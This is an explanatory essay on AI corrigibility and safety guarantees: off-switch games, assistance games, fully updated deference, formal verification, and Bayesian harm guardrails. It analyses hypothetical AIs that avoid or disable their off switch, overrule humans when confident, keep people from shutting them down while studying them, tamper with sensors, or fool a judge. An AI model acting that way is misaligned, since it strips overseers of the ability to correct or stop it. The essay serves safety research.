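Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers to a human who never makes mistakes, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

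If she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − $e$) × 10 − 0.4 × $e$ × 10, or 6 − 10$e$. The table compares this robot with one that is 99% confident in the action.

| | 60% confident | 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 9.8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless human | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability $e$ | 6 − 10$e$ | 9.9 − 10$e$ |
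| Deferring beats acting if $e$ is below | 0.4 | 0.01 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a faultless human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. For deferring to help, her decision has to depend on what the action is worth to her. If the switch went off at random, $e$ would be 0.5 and deferring would be worth only 1, less than acting.

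In this example, a robot that thinks the action is probably good defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. This is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch. But the rule depends on the robot's confidence even when that confidence is unjustified, so a robot that is wrongly 99% sure the action is good will overrule a person who makes mistakes only 5% of the time.

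In the calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty makes the robot more likely to defer but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

They also considered a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Her probability of allowing an action worth $U$ is

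$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where the $e$ is now the mathematical constant and $\beta$ measures how error-prone she is. With $\beta$ = 5, she wrongly rejects an action worth 10 about 12% of the time and an action worth 1 about 45% of the time. This is encouraging for deference, provided that real people err in this way.

### Reasons not to ask

Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) discusses Russell's example of an AI assistant, Rob, that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Suppose Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking first has an expected value of 40.5, since there is a 90% chance that she says yes, and the booking is then worth 45 on average. Neth points out that Rob might mishear her. Asking is better by only half a point, so Rob should book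 without asking if it would mishear more than about 1.2% of her answers.

Neth also questions whether the machine would choose to learn. The theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information, because the information could mislead it. Exact updating is also so computationally hard that a realistic machine could not be certain that it would always update correctly. Neth argues that any such doubt makes it rational to refuse information in some situations. This removes the guarantee, though it does not show that such situations are common.

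### A mistake in the robot's model

The off-switch theorem also assumes that the robot's account of human preferences is correct apart from the unknown $\theta$. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens if a programmer gets that account wrong. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games.)

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. A robot with this error always prefers the risky action, so nothing the human tells it about $\theta$ will change its choice. There is a 5% chance that the robot has the error and the risky action is worth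 −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other 95% of cases are worth at most 2 each and so add at most 1.9, which leaves the game's expected value negative whatever the human does. Adding an off switch makes no difference if the robot can decide whether to obey it.

A hard-coded switch that the robot has to obey helps. The human asks for the safe action and switches the robot off if it disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the switch works if it can. Offering a large reward for shutting down makes even a sound robot shut itself off. Compensating the robot for exactly what it would lose by shutting down fails if it gains even slightly from avoiding the switch, for example by using the switch's parts for something else.

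The robot could also test its own model. In a proposal that Carey takes from *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), the robot obeys every order for a set period, and afterwards acts on its own judgement only if its model predicted those orders accurately. Carey's counterexample is a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one. It predicts its orders perfectly during the trial period, then takes the bad action every time. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that people can verify, and thinks it is feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game.

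### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky makes a more general objection in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. Suppose an AI sees its programmers reach for the off switch and concludes that it has been pursuing the wrong goal. It considers the two remaining goals equally likely. It could score 100 if it knew which was right, but can expect only 50 if it guesses or divides its effort. If it shuts down, people will pursue the right goal themselves and score 60. Shutting down therefore looks better than carrying on.

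But the AI could instead stop people from switching it off, study them until it is 95% sure of the goal, and then pursue that goal for an expected score of 95. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to learn from people, but not necessarily to obey them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of such sources as a condition for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

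This would do little harm if the AI ended up with the right goal. The danger is that its rule for learning about the goal is wrong, so that further evidence leads it to the wrong answer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post by Scott Alexander, describes an AI that is sure people want a universe full of paperclips but doesn't know which colour they would like. It asks them, learns that they prefer red, then kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

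Alexander published a reply from Russell, who argued that an AI could be certain of something so wrong only if its prior had ruled out every other goal. Even if the prior excluded people's exact preferences, the AI might settle on a goal that gave them 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve alone. Russell also pointed out that "keep observing" is itself an action people might object to, because the AI might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the AI was sure observing was harmless, it would have a reason to ask first.

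Yudkowsky answered that the AI would stop learning once more evidence was no longer worth gathering, even if it was still uncertain, and would then act on an average of the goals that remained possible. He thinks that with any learning rule people currently know how to state, this average would be so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about. With a perfect learning rule, the AI would do the right thing but still would not let people correct it.

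Alexander concluded that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. Russell's answer depends on the AI's prior including a model close enough to the truth, which is the realizability assumption applied to human values. Yudkowsky seems to be right that uncertainty about the goal does not protect against a mistake in the rule for resolving it. But his objection applies mainly to an AI that could defeat its programmers and then easily study them. A weaker AI has a real incentive to ask people what they want if asking is the easiest way to find out.

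### Preferences or mistakes?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a robot could not learn the right goal just by watching people, however long it watched. The paper divides a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the actions.

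Suppose a woman buys a lottery ticket every week. She may enjoy the suspense and be perfectly rational, want to be rich and misjudge the odds, or want to avoid playing and always do the opposite of what she wants. All three explanations fit her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So even a robot that could predict everything she would ever do could not rule out any set of preferences. Whatever it then did on her behalf, the loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some preferences.

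Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simpler explanations, as AIXI does, doesn't help here. If you reverse both a person's preferences and her planner, her behaviour stays the same, and the new explanation is only slightly longer. The explanation that she wants exactly what she does is simpler than the true one, because it doesn't have to describe her biases separately. If the true explanation takes 100 more bits, a prior like AIXI's favours the false one by about 10³⁰ to 1. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem, because the length of an explanation depends on the programming language.

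A designer therefore has to supply what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as which kinds of behaviour count as mistakes. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they presumably share many of these assumptions, but the designer still has to get them right. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that a robot that treats a systematically biased person as someone who makes random errors can reach worse conclusions than if it had learned nothing. But a robot that models her biases correctly can sometimes learn more from her than from a rational person.

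*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistance game includes uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. No single utility function represents the person in Thornley's example, who cannot rank two careers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but does not assume that every pair of options can be ranked. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of this game in which the robot can also block or cause its own shutdown.

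### Larger assistance games

Before 2025, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, most with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house from a plan that the AI assistant cannot see, and the assistant has to watch the player to work out what to build.

The best version of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm built only about 7% of the house. Most blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place very few. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the goal and the player's next action, then searches through possible moves, as the Go and chess program AlphaZero does. Working with a simulated player, it built 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built only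 3%.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the assistants with real players, who rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would remove others like them.

The experiment partly answers the complaint in Alexander's post that modern training methods have no natural place for uncertainty about a goal. In AssistanceZero, the network's outputs include a probability for each type of block at each position. But the goal is a grid of blocks that a program can check exactly, which makes it much easier to specify than human values. The study measured how helpful the assistant was and did not test whether it would let people switch it off.

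The assistant needed a realistic model of the player. Simulated players trained only to maximise reward finished at least 79% of the house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 games, and the best simulated players combined planning with imitation of those people.

They suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would chat with it, and another model, given the task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have less reason to fool the user and more reason to ask questions, though it might still learn to fool the judge.

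Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied how well two players can learn to work together over many rounds. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies, far too many to try. Their algorithms are efficient and, in the long run, guarantee 1 − 1/$e$, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that efficient randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

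This is a worst-case limit, and many games may be easier. But this version of the game gives the robot two advantages that a real assistant might lack: it sees the reward after each round, and its actions don't change the human's preferences.

### Ranking obedience above usefulness

In the designs so far, a machine defers because it expects to learn something. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a goal in its own right. The assistant has five separate objectives, in this order of priority:

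1. wait for human approval
2. keep the off switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid irreversible effects
5. do the task

The first objective is weighted so heavily that success at the task can never make up for acting without approval. In the off-switch game, the robot that is 99% confident in its action and faces a human who errs 5% of the time acts, because acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4. On its first objective, Nayebi's assistant gets +1 for waiting and −1 for acting. If that objective has a weight of 100 and the task has a weight of 1, waiting gains 200 points on the first objective and loses 0.4 on the task. The assistant therefore waits, however confident it is. It also waits before every other action, which would make it slow to work with.

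Nayebi proves that no single reward function can make an agent fully correctable in every situation if some situations include chances to tamper with the reward. For a single round, the five-part design provably defers to the human, preserves the off switch, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, even if the human is not rational. But an obedient machine can still do harm if people approve harmful actions, so the proof that it benefits people assumes that they reliably stop actions they should expect to be harmful.

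Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to objectives that the machine has learned imperfectly, but only under demanding conditions. Each safety margin has to exceed $2M\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $M$ is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible task reward. The smallest margin is less than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, and $M$ is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. This means the assistant cares less than a ninth as much about each round as about the one before. The upper limit on the probability of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. When $\gamma$ is 0.1, one of its factors passes a billion by the tenth round. The theorem therefore guarantees little about an assistant that has to plan ahead or work for hours.

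Nayebi also considers what happens if an attacker rewrites the agent. No program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. For any program, someone could build an agent that misbehaves only if that program eventually stops. A checker that worked on every agent could then tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. People may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe, or they can use only agents they can check. Nayebi also argues that a checker can efficiently decide whether an agent breaks the rules within a limited number of steps, but an agent that passes could still break them on the next step.

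## Guaranteed safe AI: can safety be proved?

Nayebi showed that no program can judge every possible agent, but people may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe. Some researchers want to require such a proof before an AI is switched on. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only route to an AGI that people can be sure of controlling. Even a superintelligence cannot do what is mathematically impossible, and a simple program can check a proof, so people need not trust whoever found it. They therefore proposed that a powerful AI write its code together with a proof that the code meets human requirements, which is known as proof-carrying code. Special hardware would run only code that came with a proof.

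Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more general framework. Its many co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Russell and Bengio. The framework has three parts:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The **safety specification** is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a certificate, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The certificate can be an outright proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

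Guaranteed safe AI relaxes the requirement for explicit design. People must be able to read the world model and the specification, but the AI itself can be an opaque neural network.

### A controller for a power grid

Britain's electricity grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand, and a large deviation can cause blackouts. Suppose the specification is that the frequency must stay within 0.5 Hz of its target. In a much simplified world model, $x$ is the deviation now, $u$ is the controller's correction, and $d$ is a jolt from changes in supply and demand. The deviation one second later is

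$$x' = x + u + d,\qquad |d|\le 0.2$$

A neural network chooses $u$. The verifier divides the permitted range of $x$ into small intervals and calculates limits on the network's output across each one, splitting an interval again if the limits are too loose. Suppose it establishes that the correction always cancels half the deviation, give or take 0.05 Hz. Then, whenever the deviation is at most 0.5 Hz,

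$$|x'|\le \tfrac12|x|+0.05+0.2\le 0.5$$

If the grid's frequency starts within the permitted band, it will still be there a second later, and the same reasoning applies to every second after that. A finite calculation therefore covers every frequency in the band for as long as the controller runs, without anyone needing to understand how the network works.

The world model could also allow for rare, larger jolts. If the chance of one is at most one in a billion each second, the certificate proves that the risk of leaving the band is at most about 3% a year.

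A real grid has far too many variables for this simple calculation. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme on this approach, suggests training a neural network to find the certificate. The certificate is a quantity that behaves like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction, which keeps falling until the pendulum comes to rest. Finding such a quantity can be very hard, but checking it is much easier. Ammann also envisages a monitor that compares incoming measurements with the world model, and a backup controller.

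### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of what programs do, rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof works like Nayebi's argument about agents. For instance, a program could run any harmless calculation and then send the command "disconnect the city". To determine whether any given program of this kind is safe, an algorithm would have to determine whether its calculation ever stops.

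The theorem concerns a procedure that must correctly classify every program, but a developer can choose to run one whose safety is easy to prove. For example, a program could cap a neural network's proposed power output at 50 megawatts by passing on whichever figure is smaller. The result would never exceed 50 megawatts, whatever the network proposed.

Proof-carrying code rejects any program without a valid proof, so the checker never has to decide whether a rejected program was safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) points out the drawback that an AI will be unable to take some safe actions because their proofs are too long.

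### Stronger claims of impossibility

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can check a fixed, finite system, at least in principle, but argues that they cannot certify an AGI that rewrites itself. The central theorem, an application of Rice's theorem, is that under certain conditions no algorithm can tell for every program whether a rewrite will preserve its safety. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

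The theorem assumes that the AI can rewrite itself in any way, and Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that it need not apply to an AI that can make only a small, fixed set of changes. The conclusion about generality depends on saying that a system "stops changing" if it keeps computing the same function. Such an agent can still learn, because a fixed function can use everything the agent has experienced to choose its next action. AIXI, for example, can learn about any computable world using a formula that never changes.

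Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a system can pass every test at every stage of its development and still be unsafe. At stage 1,000, for instance, it might behave well on inputs 0 to 1,000 and badly on input 1,001. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but it assumes that the verifier has access only to the system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs. The grid's verifier examined the network itself and covered every frequency in the band. Another theorem assumes that only an AGI can supervise an AGI, so every supervisor needs its own supervisor. With proof-carrying code, the supervisor can be a small program that checks proofs, no matter how intelligent the AI that found them is.

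In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that verification takes too long even when it is possible in principle. One harmful input is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but showing that it is safe may require ruling out an enormous number of inputs. Yao says the problem is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Like the hardness results for Bayesian networks, this concerns the worst case. Yao assumes that the AI can follow any rule on a large set of inputs, and that the verifier must handle whichever rule it follows. A developer who designs a system and its proof together can avoid the hard cases, but one who trains the most capable network possible and asks for a proof afterwards may not be able to.

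Yao also argues that safe systems occupy zero volume in the space of possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. But zero volume is a problem only if the search is random. Whole numbers, for example, take up zero length on the number line and are easy to find.

Yao's "Enumeration Paradox" is a stronger objection. People use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for complex behaviour, but teaching a machine to be safe requires examples that cover those same rules. The paradox does not affect the grid, because one line of mathematics covers every case. Nobody has such a line for "avoid harm", so the paradox is a real difficulty for the specification.

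Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, under strict definitions of these terms. An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, although it may decline to answer. A trusted system is one that people assume is accurate. A human-level system can solve every problem that a human can provably solve.

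In the simplest version of their proof, a program asks the AI whether the program will stop. If the AI says yes, the program runs forever; otherwise it stops. An accurate AI cannot say yes, because that would make the answer false, so the program stops. People who trust the AI can use this reasoning to prove that the program stops, so they can solve a problem that the AI cannot.

The result depends mostly on the definition of "human-level", since a single failure on a puzzle about itself disqualifies the AI. A person would be equally stuck if the program took her answer and did the opposite. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions may avoid the conflict. A grid controller never needs to answer such a question, but an AI that has to approve its own successor might, and MIRI ran into trouble with Löb's theorem in that case.

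The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares a permanently safe AGI to a perpetual motion machine. In a podcast interview, he argued that guaranteeing permanent safety would mean writing the most complex software ever made, with no bugs, and keeping it that way for a century or more. Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, especially if the system modifies itself. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down his argument.

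No theorem rules out bug-free software in the way that physics rules out perpetual motion. The case against it is that nobody has yet built a complex system without bugs. Not every bug matters, since a grid controller with a faulty display can still keep the frequency steady. The argument relies mainly on the word "permanent". A system with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each year will almost certainly fail eventually, but its chance of failing within a century is only 0.1%. Many people would accept that risk for a power grid, though perhaps not for an AI that could end humanity.

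Yampolskiy's other premise, that a self-modifying AI could store some of its code outside the verified system, is a more serious problem for the proposals. The proof would not cover what that code did. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware is meant to prevent this, but it would have to replace nearly every computer powerful enough to run the code.

### A proof covers a model

Andrew Dickson raised a more practical objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof gives certainty about a system of symbols, not about the physical world. Dickson argued that the AI threats people most fear are too complex to model, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to predict what would happen.

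Even the grid example shows the problem. Suppose the frequency is already 0.5 Hz too low when a large power station fails and causes a 0.3 Hz jolt. The deviation could reach 0.6 Hz, outside the permitted band. The proof is valid, but only if jolts never exceed 0.2 Hz. A monitor could detect the larger jolt and switch to the backup controller, but by then the frequency would have left the band.

Engineers routinely rely on imperfect models, and proofs about models have protected real machines. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, whose verified software withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter. Software is a favourable case, however, because manufacturers build computer chips to behave like their mathematical models. The grid controller is also fairly favourable, because it outputs a number whose effects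 engineers largely understand. A chatbot outputs text, so its world model would have to predict what people do after reading it, and people were not built to match a model. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger against proving a general-purpose AI safe than against proving a controller safe.

The specification can fail even when the world model is accurate. A controller could keep the grid's frequency steady by cutting off a city whenever demand rose. The designers could forbid that, but they would then have to decide which customers should lose power first in an emergency and how much risk is acceptable. Ammann treats such decisions as an open social problem and is looking for ways to let the people affected deliberate about them.

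### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, the amount of work needed to write proofs was also a serious obstacle. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an article from the verification company Runtime Verification, says that verifying seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, took years of expert work. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026).

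A month later, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that six checkers confirmed it. Mathematicians can rely on the result without reading the proof. The work of writing proofs is therefore a much weaker objection to guaranteed safe AI than it was in 2023. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) observes that people have moved from asking how they could prove something about a system to asking what they can prove about it.

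Mathematicians agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis meant long before anyone proved it, but nobody has a comparable statement of what makes an AGI safe. Making proofs easier to produce therefore does not answer Goertzel's doubt that anyone can write down the right goal. Even in mathematics, a valid proof can prove the wrong thing. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13%, did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed.

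Tolmach and Klaus describe how this can happen. Researchers gave an AI a false step to translate into Lean: if $3^x=5$, then $3^{x+2}=51$. The correct value is 45, since $3^{x+2}$ is nine times $3^x$. The AI's translation made $x$ a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x=5$, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. A safety proof could be worthless for the same reason if its world model contained an assumption that no real grid satisfies.

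An AI can also produce a world model of the wrong thing. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers, it returned a near-textbook version of the underlying algorithm. The model passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd. Across leading AI systems, such models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for matching the real code. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the match between the verified model and the real system as one test of a proof's quality.

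Good remedies exist for software. A program that follows fixed rules can translate the code into a model, so people don't have to rely on an AI's interpretation. Engineers can also run the model and the original code on the same inputs and compare the results. AI may also become better at writing world models and specifications. However, people have to judge for themselves whether a specification describes what they want, whereas a small program can check a proof from an untrustworthy AI. If an AI also writes the specification, people need a reason to trust it or a way to find its mistakes.

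### Safeguarded AI changes course

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, lead author on the 2024 framework, was the programme's first director. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would help build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

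The programme has since given up much of that plan. It cancelled the £18 million project to develop the machine-learning part and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks. Existing projects will run to completion, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Nora Ammann is now the director, and Dalrymple is an adviser.

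Ammann gives two reasons for the change: AI advanced faster than the programme had expected, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper became less likely. ARIA adds that the rapid progress in AI disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Even a perfect gatekeeper can't protect against an AI whose developer doesn't use it. These reasons concern the timing claim more than the mathematics.

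The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, where Dickson's objection is weakest. As of December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, with AI doing much of the work. Each team works in eight-week cycles, and a separate group tries to break the team's software. ARIA still hopes to move on to power grids and medical devices.

One of the funded projects, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs large language models. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the goal as proving that heavily optimised software computes the same function as a simple mathematical definition of the model. This would rule out many programming errors, but the verified software would still reproduce any dangerous advice the model itself gave.

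## A Bayesian guardrail: bounding the probability of harm

The power grid's verifier relied on a single world model, so its proof depended on that model being right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, asked what a system could guarantee if it did not know which of many world models was right. Their system keeps a posterior over theories of how the world works, and each theory gives a probability of harm for any action. When an agent proposes an action, the system looks for a theory that is plausible and cautious, and blocks the action if the risk under that theory exceeds a set limit. This component, called a guardrail, checks each action separately, so nobody has to certify the whole agent in advance.

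Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that expert. If the committee acts on its most pessimistic member's estimate, the true risk cannot be higher than that estimate. But a large committee will nearly always include someone who predicts disaster, so the system also needs a rule for which members to ignore.

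### Three theories about a valve

Suppose an AI that runs a chemical plant proposes to open a valve, and harm means a leak. The guardrail has three theories about the valve.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of a leak | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve is sound | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| The valve is worn | 0.09 | 2% | 0.18% |
| The valve is cracked | 0.01 | 60% | 0.60% |
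| Average | | | 0.87% |

If the limit is 1%, a guardrail that uses the average lets the AI open the valve, but one that uses the worse of the two leading theories gets 2% and blocks it.

The cautious guardrail also blocks actions whose risk is well within the limit. If the posteriors are accurate, the valve is sound in nine cases out of ten, and opening it then carries only a tenth of the permitted risk. Over 1,000 such proposals, the average-based guardrail would allow every one, and about nine leaks would result. The cautious guardrail would prevent those leaks, but the AI would never open a valve. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a leak could poison a town, but not if it would take only an hour to mop up.

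Using the worst of the leading theories can also be less cautious than using the average. If a worn valve leaked only 0.5% of the time, the worse of the two leading theories would give 0.5%, while the average would be about 0.74%, because it still includes the cracked-valve theory. The number of theories the guardrail considers therefore matters a great deal.

### The bound for independent data

In the simplest case, the observations are independent draws from the same source, like tests on valves picked at random from one production line. The list of theories may be infinite, as long as they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. No two theories may make identical predictions, and the true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues show that the true theory's posterior then approaches 1, and that after some number of observations $N$ it remains the largest from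 then on. Each observation multiplies the odds of the true theory against a rival by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that observation. Some observations lower these odds, but the true theory gains on average, and the gains add up over many independent observations.

The guardrail picks the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. If $\tau^*$ is the true theory, then after $N$ observations

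$$P(\text{harm}\mid\tau^*)\le P(\text{harm}\mid\tilde\tau)$$

This holds because the true theory now has the largest posterior. A rival theory can therefore match its product of posterior and harm probability only if the rival's harm probability is at least as high.

For the valve, the products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.006, so the guardrail uses the cracked-valve theory and blocks the action. But the theorem does not establish how large $N$ is, and before that point the guardrail can underestimate the risk. If a cracked valve leaked 10% of the time, its product would be 0.001, and the guardrail would use the worn valve's 2%. If the valve was cracked, that estimate would be five times too low. Logical induction had the same defect, because nobody could tell when its guarantee had taken effect.

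### The bound for dependent data

An agent's observations are not independent, because what it sees depends on what it has done, so the true theory's posterior may never approach 1. For example, the agent's observations can't distinguish two theories that disagree only about an action it never takes. But the true theory's posterior is unlikely to fall far below its prior. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior never falls below $\delta$ times the prior.

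The proof uses the quantity 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the only rival theory is that it is fair, and each theory has a prior of 1/2. The quantity starts at 2. Heads changes it to 1.625 and tails to 3.5, so its average after one toss is still 0.8 × 1.625 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 2. In general the average never rises, even if later data depend on earlier data. Bengio and colleagues compare the quantity to a share price from which nobody can expect to profit. The price has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value, because otherwise an investor could make money on average by buying the share and selling it at that level.

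The guardrail therefore ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the sum of its own posterior and those of all theories ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, the true theory is kept at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$. As long as it is kept, the highest harm estimate from the kept theories is at least as high as the true probability of harm. This guarantee applies from the first observation.

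A strong guarantee requires a small $\alpha$, which means keeping many theories. Suppose the three valve theories began with equal priors. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.05 keeps the sound-valve and worn-valve theories and drops the cracked-valve theory, but the guarantee then holds with a probability of just under 85%. Raising that probability to 99% requires an $\alpha$ below 0.0033, which brings back the cracked-valve theory and raises the estimated risk from 2% to 60%.

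The theorem also offers some protection against sensor tampering. One theory might define harm as a leak, and another as a leak that the sensors record. While the sensors work, no evidence can distinguish the two theories. If the agent disables a sensor, the records will favour the wrong one. But if $\alpha$ is small enough, both theories will very probably still be among those the guardrail checks when the agent first proposes to tamper. The guardrail can then block the proposal, provided that tampering is harm under the true theory.

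### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten random bits, and a single hidden list of ten bits sets the rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a 1, and each pull adds random noise. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely, updates its beliefs after every pull, and favours arms with high expected rewards. If a reward exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the average reward of a typical best arm, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. Episodes last at most 25 pulls, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

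One guardrail used the true hidden list, information it would not normally have. With a strict limit on the risk of each pull, it prevented nearly all explosions. With a limit of 10% per pull, it allowed many, because taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the guardrail for dependent data rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse.

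This is a weak result for the method. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.001, close to the point where the guardrail blocks almost everything. With larger values of $\alpha$, the guardrail still overestimated the risk more often than the theorem required. But for actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the risk.

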